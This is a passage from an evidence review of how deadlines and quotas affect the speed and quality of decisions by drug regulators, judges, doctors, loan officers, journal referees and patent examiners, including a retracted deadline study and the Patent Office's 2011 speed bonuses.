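For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limits for reviewing new drugs. That year, Congress let it charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency had to finish nine in ten reviews on time. It had six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and twelve months for the rest. A 1997 law cut the twelve months to ten. If the FDA missed the nine-in-ten target, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid for staff. Each drug has its own deadline, as each patient does under the four-hour limit in English emergency departments.

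*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. It estimated the chance, in each month of review, that the agency would approve a drug still waiting for a decision. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the deadlines took effect, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

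For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month and moved to the tenth when the deadline moved there. The tenth month didn't stand out clearly from the eleventh and twelfth, but the shift is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

### Were the drugs less safe?

In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that 14% of drugs approved in the two months before the deadline later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted safety withdrawals and new black-box warnings, the most prominent warnings on a US drug label, as serious safety problems.

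The FDA then pointed out mistakes in their data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed many too. The corrected figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of the 226 others.

The correction reduced the ratio from nearly five to about three. The new percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed records could change the result substantially. Even if every record is now right, the small counts make the difference uncertain due to chance, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 2 to 18 percentage points.

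The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the number of drugs already available for it, priority status, year of submission and the company's experience. Near-deadline drugs had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The standard errors imply confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 9 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Near-deadline drugs also drew more safety alerts.

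In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that this study left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. When they used a cleaned data set and added controls, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also challenged the 2008 paper.

Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, studied 219 drugs using an internal FDA database. Companies had submitted the drugs from late 1997 onward and launched them before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new black-box warnings. Neither outcome was associated with "review time windows", which RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes as how close the approval came to the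 FDA's goal date.

Drugs that carried a black-box warning at approval were 3.9 times as likely as other drugs to receive a new one later. The 2012 study's main models did not adjust for these earlier warnings. This may be a flaw, because a drug with known dangers may take longer to review and is also more likely to need a further warning.

A group led by Nicholas Downing of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston followed 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 (Healio, *Almost one-third of FDA-approved therapeutics had postmarket safety events*, 2017). The 24% approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events seen in the rest, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 3.1. The group asked readers to interpret the findings cautiously.

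The two 2017 studies cover many of the same years but count different things. Downing's group included biological products and also counted FDA safety communications, which are usually milder than a withdrawal or a black-box warning and made up 59 of the group's 123 events. The near-deadline difference could come mostly from these communications. The FDA staff may also have had too few serious events, at most 41, to detect a moderate effect.

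### Hurried reviews or doubtful drugs?

Case selection is hard to rule out in all of these studies. Reviewers can approve a clear application early but may use all the available time when they have doubts about a drug. Drugs approved near the deadline would then be riskier even if no one hurried. Downing's group found that products reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events of those with longer reviews, which fits this explanation.

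That result also makes the findings harder to interpret for priority drugs, whose six-month reviews take only about 180 days. Multiplying the two ratios from Downing's group (1.90 × 0.46) gives 0.87. Taken at face value, this figure implies that a priority drug approved just before its deadline should have slightly fewer safety events than a similar drug with a longer review and no deadline near.

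Carpenter and colleagues have some evidence suggesting that haste is the cause. They compared drugs approved near the deadline with drugs that the FDA had approved at a similar stage of review before the deadlines existed, and the results agreed with their main findings. But they note that methods of detecting safety problems have improved, which could make the later drugs look worse.

They also found that the FDA consulted its advisory committees, which are panels of outside experts, less often about near-deadline drugs, although the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. If these drugs were simply the doubtful ones, one would expect the agency to seek advice on them more often.

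A rushed review can harm patients even when the drug deserves approval, if it produces a poor label. The label tells doctors what dose to use and which patients should avoid the drug. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff were concerned about a rush to finish labels at the end of the review.

Drugs approved near a deadline probably have somewhat more reported safety problems than others, but it is less clear that another month of review would have prevented many of them.

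### December, month-ends and holidays

The FDA's deadlines fall throughout the year, so they don't explain why approvals also surge at certain times of the year. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, by Cohen, Gurun and Li, covers 3,312 US approvals from 1980 to 2016, plus 4,871 from the European Union, several European countries, Japan, China and South Korea.

December had 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across the year. The US also had 45.5% more approvals from the 21st of the month onward than in an earlier ten-day block, though about 4 percentage points of that difference arise because the last block is slightly longer.

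The holiday results are more informative. In the week before Thanksgiving, the FDA approved roughly 50% more drugs than in other weeks outside December, while regulators abroad approved slightly fewer than usual. Approvals in Asia rose in the week before Lunar New Year, but those in the United States and Europe did not.

The approval dates for other countries are less reliable than the American ones. For those countries, Cohen, Gurun and Li used the first date on which a commercial database listed a drug as registered or launched. Companies can choose when to launch their drugs, so their choices may explain part of the December surge abroad, which is larger than the American one.

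The researchers found no formal target that would produce these patterns. The FDA reports its output for a fiscal year that ends in September, so a push to raise that total should come then. They think regulators are finishing pending work so that they can start the next period afresh. In years when regulators had approved relatively few drugs by the end of November, they approved an especially large number in December.

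### Did companies aim for December?

Companies might cause the surge themselves if they expect a tired reviewer to be lenient. To get a December decision, a company would submit a standard drug in February, ten months ahead, or a priority drug in June, six months ahead.

Cohen, Gurun and Li tested this with US application dates from after 1998. They worked out when each approved drug would have received its decision if the FDA had taken exactly the time allowed. These expected dates didn't cluster in December, which is good evidence that companies weren't creating the surge.

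Drugs with an expected date in December also had no more reports of adverse effects than other drugs, but this part of the test is weaker. The estimate with the most controls is about 12% fewer reports, with a confidence interval from 41% fewer to 31% more, so companies could still have submitted somewhat riskier drugs for December.

The researchers also checked whether regulators saved difficult drugs for the end of the year. Drugs approved in December were no more likely than others to have an unusual chemical structure or a new biological target. These measures don't cover other reasons a drug can be hard to judge, such as an ambiguous trial result.

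### How much more harm?

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved earlier in the year. For approvals in the last part of any month, the difference was about 24% in the United States and 8% in Europe. Drugs that more people take get more reports, but adjusting the US figures for the number of prescriptions did not shrink the December difference.

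The holiday figures raise doubts about these estimates, though. US drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving had about 2.4 times as many reports as others, which seems far too large a difference for one hurried week to cause. The FDA doesn't rush before Lunar New Year, so drugs it approved then should look normal. But in the analysis of serious effects, these drugs had about 65% more reports and a similar excess of deaths. Both differences were statistically significant and larger than those for December.

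A few heavily reported drugs may explain these results. The researchers entered a drug once for each disease it treats. Their margins of error account for similarities between drugs for the same disease, but not for repeated entries of the same drug, so the estimates are probably less precise than they look. Even without correcting for the repeated entries, the confidence interval for the US December figure runs from about zero to 51%.

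Cohen, Gurun and Li estimate that rushed reviews cost between 1,400 and 9,000 lives a year. For the lower figure, they start with 77 December drugs a year and 1,200 reports for a typical drug. They then take 20% of the total as the excess and assume that 7.6% of the excess reports involve a death:

77 × 1,200 × 0.20 × 0.076 ≈ 1,400.

The total from this calculation is better read as an illustration than as a count, because it assumes that haste explains the whole difference and that the drug caused every reported death. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the FDA's reporting system records suspected links between drugs and harm, and that many cases are never reported to it.

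The researchers also accept that they can't tell whether the surge harms patients overall. If regulators are usually too cautious, a more lenient review might help more people than it hurts. But that wouldn't be a reason to limit the leniency to drugs that happen to be waiting in December.

### Why a rush without a quota matters

The evidence for these surges is much stronger than the evidence that they cause harm, and it affects how to interpret the studies of quotas. If drug regulators hurry before holidays even without a quota, an employer who abolishes one may not end the rush entirely.

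It is also harder to tell how much of a surge a quota has caused when the deadline falls at the end of the month. Croatian court presidents check judges' output then, but that is also a natural time to finish pending cases, so some of the surge might remain if the checks stopped. This month-end habit explains less at the US Patent Office, because a two-week quota period can end at any point in the month.

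Regulators can be under pressure even without a quota, however. In December 2018, the head of the FDA publicised a record number of new approvals, and news reports compare the yearly totals. Reviewers who know that others will count their approvals at the end of December may behave much as if they had a target.

This may also explain why hurried drug regulators seem to lean towards approval while hurried patent examiners lean towards rejection. Outsiders see a new drug at once but may not learn about its side effects for years, and a regulator gets little credit for the harm a rejection prevented. The comparison is incomplete because the researchers had no dates for rejected drugs, so they could not check whether rejections also surge in December.

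### Spending money before it expires

Many organisations lose any money they haven't spent by the end of the fiscal year. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) examined nearly all US federal contracts. Spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. That week accounted for about 9% of the year's contract spending, compared with the 2% it would have had if spending were even.

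They also had quality scores for computing projects worth $130 billion. Year-end projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times as likely as others to score below the central value.

Liebman and Mahoney attribute the surge to uncertainty. An agency doesn't know early in the year what it will need later, so it keeps some money in reserve to avoid running out. If the need doesn't arise, the agency has to spend the reserve quickly on whatever is available. In Cauley's model, uncertainty would instead make police officers start early, because they might otherwise run out of time.

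The pressure here comes from expiring money rather than a count of decisions, so a low project score doesn't necessarily mean the review was careless. Suppose an official thinks a project is worth only 60 cents for every dollar it costs. In March, the official would turn it down and keep the money for something better. In the last week of the year, the official would lose any unspent money, and so may approve the project even after studying the proposal as carefully as ever.

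Haste may add to the problem, since staff have to arrange several times the usual value of contracts in a few days. But a general habit of finishing pending work before the year ends probably isn't the main cause, because the one agency that could carry unspent computing funds into the next year had no year-end surge in computing spending and no drop in quality.

### Loans at the end of the month

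Mortgage officers are more like the reviewers in earlier sections, because they decide applications one by one and often have a monthly minimum. *Nonlinear incentives and mortgage officers' decisions* (Tzioumis and Gee, 2013) used daily records from a US commercial bank with such a minimum. Officers greatly increased their output towards the end of the month, partly by processing applications faster and partly by approving some marginal ones. Borrowers with mortgages from the last working day of the month were the most likely to fall behind on their payments.

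A loan officer who approves an applicant they would normally refuse adds a risky loan that would not otherwise exist. Patent examiners who saved close calls for the last day, by contrast, may have changed only the order of their work.

Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a controlled experiment in which a company switched loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on loan volume. The officers made 31% more loans, the loans were 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%.

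Suppose the officers had previously made 100 loans, of which 5 defaulted. They would now make 131, of which about 8.4 would default, a rate of 6.4%. If the original 100 loans were no worse than before, the 31 extra loans would account for 3.4 defaults, a rate of about 11%. Extra loans a little over twice as risky as usual could therefore explain the whole increase, even if officers were as careful as before with ordinary applicants. But Agarwal and Ben-David blame lax approvals and aggressive loan terms, so the original loans may well have become riskier too.

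This experiment is strong evidence that paying for volume can lower lending standards. It is weaker evidence about the effect of reporting dates, because the company changed how it paid officers but not when it counted their loans. Agarwal and Ben-David did find that loans made at the end of the month were more likely to perform poorly, but the borrowers who completed their loans then may have differed in other ways.

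Month-end pressure doesn't always lead to worse lending. *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior* (2019) describes a large international bank that rewarded officers for loan volume but penalised them when their loans performed poorly. The study found that officers in danger of losing their bonuses looked for more customers and monitored existing borrowers more closely, especially towards the end of the month, as bonus payments approached. It concluded that the scheme increased effort while maintaining loan quality.

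The two banks' schemes may explain the different results. An officer who only has to reach a minimum can do so by approving a doubtful borrower. If the bank also deducts pay when loans go bad, the officer has more reason to look for a better borrower or to help an existing borrower keep up with payments.

### Where is the evidence strongest?

| Approvals | Did the date cause the surge? | Were the approvals worse? | Another possible explanation |
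|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs near the FDA's deadline | Almost certainly, since the peak moved with the deadline | Disputed | Doubtful drugs take longer to review |
| Drugs before informal dates | Probably, since holiday surges differ between countries | Weak evidence | A few drugs with many reports |
| Year-end contracts | Very likely, since the agency that could keep its money had no surge | Fairly strong evidence for computing projects | Careful officials approve low-value projects to avoid losing money |
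| Month-end loans | Likely, since output rises as the bank's monthly check approaches | Fairly strong evidence, but from few lenders | Different borrowers complete loans late in the month |

The evidence on quality is better for loans and contracts than for drugs, partly because bad results are more common. Downing's group followed 222 products for a median of almost 12 years and recorded three withdrawals. A bank with thousands of loans can detect a much smaller change in its default rate and has less reason to argue about what counts as a default.

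Lending is also the closest of the four to review under a quota, but a mortgage officer who is short of the monthly minimum gains by approving a doubtful application, because a refusal produces no loan. Patent examiners and judges get credit whichever way they decide, so the loan studies are most useful for predicting what happens when an employer counts only approvals.

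## When does a deadline speed up review without making it worse?

Some deadlines speed up decisions with no measurable loss of quality. The best examples come from a court in Senegal, England's emergency departments and an economics journal, possibly because much of the time saved was time when nobody was working on the case. In September 2026, a journal retracted a well-known paper that people had cited for years as further evidence. It reported an experiment in which evenly spaced deadlines improved people's work.

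### A four-month limit in Dakar

A civil or commercial case in Dakar starts with a pre-trial stage, in which both sides submit evidence at a series of hearings. This stage used to take an average of 157 days, over two-thirds of the length of a case. In 2013, a decree required judges to finish it within four months. The court's six chambers began applying the decree on different dates between November 2013 and March 2014, which helps separate its effect from anything else that changed in the court at the time.

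Kondylis and Stein (2018), in *The Speed of Justice*, found that the pre-trial stage became 42.9 days shorter. In a later version, Kondylis and Stein (2021) let each chamber follow its own trend and put the figure at 46.1 days. The share of cases that met the four-month limit rose by 24 percentage points, from 49%. Judges faced no penalty for missing the limit and got no reminders, and the court had no system for tracking whether they met it.

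The researchers used several measures to check whether decisions got worse. After the reform, judges were no more likely to send a case back to pre-trial for more evidence or to postpone the decision. Their written reasons were about as long as before and cited as many articles of law. The losing side was also no more likely to say it would appeal.

However, the decree also let judges reject a case at the first hearing if the evidence was poor. The share of cases rejected this way rose by 16.9 percentage points. If those cases would otherwise have taken the usual 157 days, ending them at once would cut the average duration by about 27 days, more than half of the total reduction. The deadline probably explains some of the rest, since judges also held fewer hearings and more often told the parties that the next hearing would be the last.

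The early rejections also leave a gap in the evidence on quality. Most of the checks cover only cases that reached the decision stage, so they would miss a good claim that a judge wrongly threw out at the first hearing. If judges removed mostly weak cases, the remaining ones should have been somewhat easier to decide well, so an unchanged score could hide a small decline in the quality of decisions.

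Kondylis and Stein estimate that firms lost 3–5% of their monthly revenue for every 100 days a case spent in pre-trial. But when they directly compared firms whose cases began before and after the decree, the estimated difference in revenue was small and imprecise. The reform clearly made the court faster, but how much firms gained is less certain.

### Four hours in the emergency department

The four-hour target put much more pressure on English hospitals than the decree put on judges in Dakar. Managers could lose their jobs over poor waiting times, and in 2011/12 the fine for a late patient was about twice the average payment for treating one. The spike in departures just before four hours shows that staff responded, but it could easily have meant that doctors were sending people home too early.

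Gruber and colleagues found that patients did better under the target. The table shows their estimates of its effects. The first row covers patients who stayed between 3 and 6⅔ hours, and the other rows cover patients who left in the last hour before the limit. Costs and deaths also include those in the weeks after the visit.

| Outcome | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the department | −21 minutes | −8% |
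| Admitted to a ward | +4.6 points | +12% |
| Tests per patient | +0.1 | +5% |
| Cost over 30 days | not given in points | about +5% |
| Died within 30 days | −0.4 points | −14% |

There was about one fewer death for every 250 patients. The reduction lasted at least a year, although by then it amounted to only 3% of all deaths in the group.

Many of the extra admissions were probably unnecessary. The additional patients received little further treatment on the wards, and Gruber and colleagues call these admissions "placeholders" for meeting the target. So the target seems to have worsened decisions about whether to admit patients while improving the outcome that matters most.

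Extra admissions could have saved lives, so the researchers compared groups of patients. Patients with more severe diagnoses had larger cuts in waiting time but no larger increase in admissions, and their death rates fell most. When the wards were crowded, doctors admitted fewer extra patients, but deaths fell by about as much. Both patterns suggest that faster care itself helped patients. According to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission*, a study of more than 5 million patients in England also found one extra death for every 82 people whose admission was delayed by six to eight hours.

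Still, a 14% fall in deaths is large for a saving of 21 minutes. Even the patients whom staff moved ahead of the four-hour mark saved only 59 minutes on average. The estimate also depends on these patients being typical of long waiters. They had been slightly sicker in the past, which would make the true benefit larger. But the characteristics that the researchers could check explain only 6% of the variation in who died, and doctors can see much more about a patient than those characteristics. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size is less certain.

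### Four weeks to referee a paper

Academic journals send papers to referees, who advise the editor on whether to publish them. In *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, Chetty, Saez and Sandor (2014) ran an experiment with 1,500 referees at the Journal of Public Economics. They randomly gave some referees six weeks to submit their reports and others four. A third group had four weeks and received $100 for meeting the deadline, and a fourth group was told the journal would publish their turnaround times.

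Cutting two weeks from the deadline reduced the median time to submit a report from 48 days to 36, though the typical referee was late either way. The cash payment cut about another eight days. Publishing turnaround times had a smaller effect, mostly on tenured professors, who responded less to the deadline and the money.

None of this had much effect on the quality of the reports, how many people agreed to review, or how quickly they reviewed for other journals. Referees therefore don't seem to have met one journal's deadline by neglecting another's.

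This is the cleanest of the three studies, because deadlines were assigned at random and nothing else changed for the four-week group. But it measured quality partly by how often the editor followed the referee's recommendation, which is a weak measure because a referee who skims a paper may reach the same verdict as one who finds the mistake in the appendix.

### Evenly spaced deadlines and a retracted study

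Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002) seemed to offer stronger evidence, because it appeared to show that deadlines improve quality. In one study, 60 people each had three weeks to proofread three documents. Those with weekly deadlines reportedly found 136 errors on average, compared with 71 for those who could hand in everything on the last day. People who set their own deadlines came in between. In the other study, students on a management course got better grades when their three papers had evenly spaced deadlines than when they chose the dates themselves.

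In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated the proofreading study with 124 people. The type of deadline did not significantly affect how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. More than half of the participants did not hand in all three documents, whereas the original paper did not indicate that anyone had dropped out.

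One earlier result did hold up. When people could set their own deadlines, about 90% did so, even though missing one cost them money.

With about 40 people in each group, the replication could have missed a moderate benefit from weekly deadlines, but it makes a near-doubling of performance very unlikely. Hyndman and Bisin also describe two experiments in which intermediate deadlines did harm. In one, people had to study for 75 hours over five weeks to earn $95. More than 60% succeeded with only a final deadline, compared with about 40% with weekly targets as well. In the other, Hyndman and Bisin think people waited until each deadline was close and then found the task harder than they had expected.

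The original data have since turned out to be unreliable. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026) examined the proofreading file that Hyndman had received in 2006. Of the 20 people in the last-day group, 18 had a "twin" whose scores matched theirs on all three documents. Scores on one document barely predicted scores on the next, whereas in the replication they were closely related. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, the three researchers found that someone had changed 13 of the 49 final grades for students who set their own deadlines, and that 12 of the changes favoured the original paper's argument that spreading out deadlines helps. They concluded that someone had tampered with the data in both studies.

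Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, accepted that much or all of it was false and asked for the retraction. In *An Update* (2026), Ariely acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that he could not explain them from the surviving records or his memory. The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). The paper is therefore no longer evidence for or against spacing out deadlines, and the replication gives little reason to expect that spacing them out improves the work.

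### What do the successful deadlines share?

The judges, doctors and referees all had a separate deadline for each case, set by when it arrived. Cases that arrived at different times therefore fell due at different times, which spread out the pressure. In a typical English emergency department, only three or four patients were close to the limit at any moment, and about as many doctors were on shift. If every patient had been due out at midnight on Sunday, the staff would have had a much harder time.

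But US drug reviews also have a separate deadline for each case, and the drugs approved just before it may be less safe. At the international bank that penalised bad loans, by contrast, officers worked harder towards a shared monthly deadline without lowering the quality of their lending. Separate deadlines therefore seem to help by preventing cases from piling up, but they can't help a reviewer who has too little time for a single case. Nor do they prevent a pile-up if they fall at the same time, as they mostly did at the US Patent Office.

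Slack seems more important. A pre-trial in Dakar involved about eight hearings over 157 days, so most of the time passed between hearings. A referee who needs one day to review a paper can find that day in four weeks nearly as easily as in six, so the shorter deadline gets the review done sooner without reducing the time spent on it.

Patent examiners seem to hurry some applications even though applications spend most of their three years waiting. The examiners' quota limits how many hours they can spend on each application, and those hours may have little slack. Similarly, a drug reviewer who needs most of the ten months to check the trial results would have to skip something if the limit became eight. This may be why the drug deadlines look more harmful, but that is a guess, because the studies of drug approvals didn't measure how many hours the reviewers worked.

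This explanation is circular if researchers infer that there was slack because quality held up. Before anyone changes the deadline, they would need to compare the hours of work a case takes with the time allowed. In the proofreading replication, people found nearly three more errors for every extra ten minutes they reported spending on a document, which gives a rough idea of what happens when a deadline cuts into the work itself. Careful checking does take time, though some of that difference may arise because more diligent people both spent longer and found more errors.

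Extra resources are a weaker explanation. The Dakar court got no extra judges for the reform, and two of its chambers closed around then, leaving more cases for the others. The four-week referees got no extra help either. English hospitals did add staff and computer systems that warned doctors when a patient was nearing the limit. Gruber and colleagues estimated the target's effect with these already in place, so the same target might have worked less well without them. The US drug agency got new money for staff along with its deadlines, but researchers still found signs of harm.

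A chance to correct the first decision also helps, though less when the correction takes a lot of work or comes after someone has been harmed. A ward can send home a patient who didn't need to be admitted, and an editor can overrule a careless referee. The patent system corrects many hasty rejections too, but only after another round of review. A regulator can withdraw a drug from sale, but only after some patients have been harmed. In Dakar, judges could send a case back for more evidence, but they didn't do so more often after the reform, so correction probably isn't why quality held up there.

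Whether a deadline makes review worse also depends on what reviewers can do to meet it. A doctor who was running out of time could meet the deadline by admitting the patient, which cost money but was usually safe. British asylum officials could meet theirs by treating a claim as withdrawn, which left the claimant without a decision.

The size of the penalty doesn't distinguish deadlines that work from those that make review worse. The Dakar deadline had no penalty and the English hospital deadline had a severe one, yet both seem to have worked. The six-month list for US judges has no formal penalty, but rulings on the most exposed motions were more likely to be reversed.

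The best-supported conditions are that reviewers have spare time and that their mistakes are easy to correct. We can't tell from the successful examples whether a deadline needs both, because a referee has plenty of spare days and an editor to catch mistakes. An office could test which matters more by copying the journal's experiment. It would give a shorter limit to some cases at random, then compare cases that a colleague would check with cases that no one would.

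## Which changes to targets reduce the rush?

The best-tested way to reduce a rush is to keep the quota but also reward reviewers for finishing each case sooner. The US Patent Office did this in 2011. The share of first decisions made on the last day fell by about half, and researchers found no loss of accuracy. The evidence for other changes, such as rolling windows, staggered dates and second reviews, is mostly indirect.

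### Bonuses for speed at the Patent Office

Before 2011, an examiner lost nothing by leaving a decision until the last day of the two-week period. The Office then began to score examiners on the average number of days they took to make each decision, and this score made up 20% of their overall rating. Examiners who met the speed targets also received a quarterly bonus of 0.25–0.75% of their salary, plus another 0.5–1% if they met the targets for four quarters.

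The reward for finishing any one case early was small. An examiner who makes 30 decisions in a quarter and finishes one of them 11 days sooner lowers the average by about nine hours. But examiners responded strongly and quickly. Most of the drop in last-day decisions came in May and June 2011, soon after the Office began introducing the scheme in April.

The table shows averages from Frakes and Wasserman for senior examiners. In 2008–10, these examiners finished 41.5% of their first decisions on the last day, compared with 21.4% in 2012–14.

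| Outcome | Last day, 2008–10 | Other days, 2008–10 | Last day, 2012–14 | Other days, 2012–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed at first decision | 5.0% | 23.4% | 18.1% | 18.2% |
| Allowed in the end | 73.8% | 78.2% | 81.4% | 81.1% |
| Days from first decision to final outcome | 333 | 252 | 262 | 240 |
| US and European decisions disagree | 32.8% | 31.9% | 28.6% | 28.8% |

Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions only with that examiner's other decisions. They found that the gap in first-decision grants before the reform was 10 to 20 percentage points, or 60–100% of the average grant rate. The gap widened in the years before 2011, then fell to about zero. Before the reform, the grant rate declined steadily through the two weeks, then dropped sharply on the last day. Afterwards, the rate varied by only 0.2 points across the whole period.

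The overall grant rate at the first decision rose from 15.8% to 18.2%. It would have stayed the same if the gap had closed only because examiners stopped saving doubtful cases for the last day. The rise therefore suggests that examiners were making fewer hasty "shotgun" rejections, although grants were becoming more common in general.

Frakes and Wasserman found that, before the reform, examiners tended to decide applications with narrower claims early in the period and broader ones later. Adjusting for the number and length of the claims hardly changed the pattern in grants, so they think this sorting explains only a small part of it. But a short, narrow claim can be a close call, so sorting may explain more than they could measure.

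### Did speed come at the cost of accuracy?

Frakes and Wasserman compared senior examiners with junior ones, because so much else changed at the Office over these years that a before-and-after comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the bonuses. Senior examiners sign off their own decisions and get credit at once. Junior examiners, at pay grade 11 and below, get credit only when a supervisor approves the work, so finishing a day sooner may gain them nothing. The bonuses should therefore have affected the senior examiners more. The researchers left out grades 12 and 13 because the reform also changed when those examiners received credit.

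After 2011, applications handled by senior examiners reached a final outcome faster relative to those handled by junior examiners, and senior examiners granted relatively more applications at the first decision. The two groups had followed similar trends before the reform. Among senior examiners, waiting times fell most in the fields where last-day decisions had been most common, which is consistent with the improvement coming from a smaller rush.

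To check accuracy, the researchers measured how often US examiners granted patents on inventions that the European Patent Office had refused, or refused inventions that it had accepted. After the reform, the rate of these disagreements didn't change for senior examiners relative to junior examiners.

This is decent but imperfect evidence that the bonuses did no serious harm. The researchers could check only about a third of applications this way, and many of the disagreements were presumably not mistakes by the US examiner. Junior examiners also faced the new incentives, so the comparison would miss any harm that affected both groups equally. It captures less than a third of the change in timing, because the gap in last-day shares between the two groups grew by only 6 points while the senior examiners' share fell by 20.

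Little benefit from a smaller rush could show up in the accuracy check either, because last-day cases were already about as accurate as others before the reform. The reform mainly made decisions faster.

### Why are there still peaks?

The chart in the NBER digest still shows a clear peak every two weeks in late 2011. According to *Examiners Who Procrastinate and How To Keep Them From Derailing Your Practice*, a post by the patent-data company Juristat, decisions have also peaked at the end of each quarter and fiscal year since the company began tracking them in 2016.

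Some peaks are expected because the Office kept the two-week quota and still let examiners catch up by the end of the quarter. The speed score was also a running average, so examiners could finish a few cases late if they finished most of them early.

With only two or three first decisions per period, steady work could account for most or all of a 21% last-day share even without haste. That would explain why outcomes no longer depended on the day.

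The comparison by day combines all the two-week periods, so it could hide a rush at the end of the quarter. If a fifth of last-day decisions fell at quarter-end, and the grant rate for those decisions was 5 percentage points lower than usual, the average grant rate for all last days would be 1 point lower than for other days. The actual gap was 0.1 points, so any remaining quarter-end effect on grant rates was probably small.

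The Office recently reduced the weight it gives to handling cases on time, which may provide another test. If the speed score smoothed out the work, the peaks should grow again. USPTO slides from October 2025 show that the Office also rates examiners on "submitting work regularly", but this is one of seven items in a category that makes up only 10% of the rating.

### The cost of constant pressure

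A daily incentive leaves examiners less flexibility and could cause stress, so Frakes and Wasserman checked whether senior examiners left after the reform. They found that the number of senior examiners did not fall relative to the number of junior examiners. This is only weak reassurance, because promotions also affect these numbers and people can be under a lot of stress without resigning.

Examiners say they have too little time. In 2016, GAO estimated from a survey that 70% of them couldn't complete a thorough examination given a typical workload. For *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts to Address Persistent Examination and Quality Challenges* (2025), GAO held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly chosen examiners. In most of the groups, examiners said they often didn't search earlier inventions thoroughly. They also said the Office paid bonuses for output and timeliness but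 not for quality.

These complaints don't show that the speed bonuses made things worse. Examiners get about 20 hours per application on average, and the quota would pressure them even without the bonuses. A comparable survey from before 2011 would be more informative.

Average speed can also be a misleading target. If the average covers only finished decisions, a reviewer can keep it fast by leaving the oldest case unfinished. The Patent Office's newer requirement that examiners take up their oldest case every two weeks limits this.

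### Shorter periods and rolling windows

Shortening the quota period gives people less time to put work off. The table applies this to the naive reviewer from the earlier ten-case example, who counts later effort at half weight. An even pace for this reviewer would be one case a day.

| Working days in the period | Cases due | Cases left for the last day | Share of all work done on a last day |
|---|---|---|---|
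| 20 | 20 | 4.0 | 20% |
| 10 | 10 | 2.8 | 28% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.0 | 41% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 67% |

Halving the period from 20 days to 10, or from 10 to 5, cuts the load on each last day by roughly 30%. The share of work done on last days rises, but only because there are more of them. An office that judged the change by this share would wrongly conclude that the rush had got worse.

Patent examiners rushed even with a two-week quota period. A one-week period would leave time for only one or two first decisions, so a single hard application could make an examiner miss the target. Frakes and Wasserman mention research on how often employers should set sales quotas, but note that sales studies provide little evidence about quality because the only outcome is whether a sale took place.

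Chen and Nagarathinam suggest rolling windows for judges, but they don't test them. With a rolling window, a manager might count the decisions from the last ten working days and repeat the count every day. This removes the shared deadline but doesn't force anyone to work evenly. Someone who decides one case a day would always have a count of ten, but so would someone who decides ten cases every tenth working day.

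The manager also has to check the count often, or work may surge before each check, as it does among Croatian judges. Chen and Nagarathinam also suggest quarterly windows. These would make the surges less frequent, but people who put work off would probably have more left at the end of each quarter.

### A different date for each reviewer

An office could also have its reviewers' periods end on different days. Suppose ten reviewers must each decide ten cases in ten working days. Each decides none on the first four days, one a day for the next five, and five on the last day.

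| | Days 1–4 | Days 5–9 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0 a day | 1 a day | 5 |
| Whole office, with the same period end | 0 a day | 10 a day | 50 |
| Whole office, with ten different period ends | 10 a day | 10 a day | 10 |

When ten reviewers' periods end on ten different days, one reviewer is at each stage of the cycle every day, so the office makes ten decisions a day. This helps the supervisors who approve the decisions, because they no longer receive 50 in one day. But each reviewer still makes half of their decisions on the last day of their own period. If the rush leads to careless work, staggering the dates won't fix it, and the problem will no longer be visible in the office's daily totals.

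Government spending follows a similar pattern. Eichenauer's *December Fever in Public Finance* used daily records of payments from 27 OECD countries to the World Bank from 2002 to 2013. The countries' fiscal years ended on different dates, and the study concluded that these year-ends caused the surges in payments. The different dates may have spread out the World Bank's receipts, but they didn't stop individual governments from rushing.

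### Carrying money or credit forward

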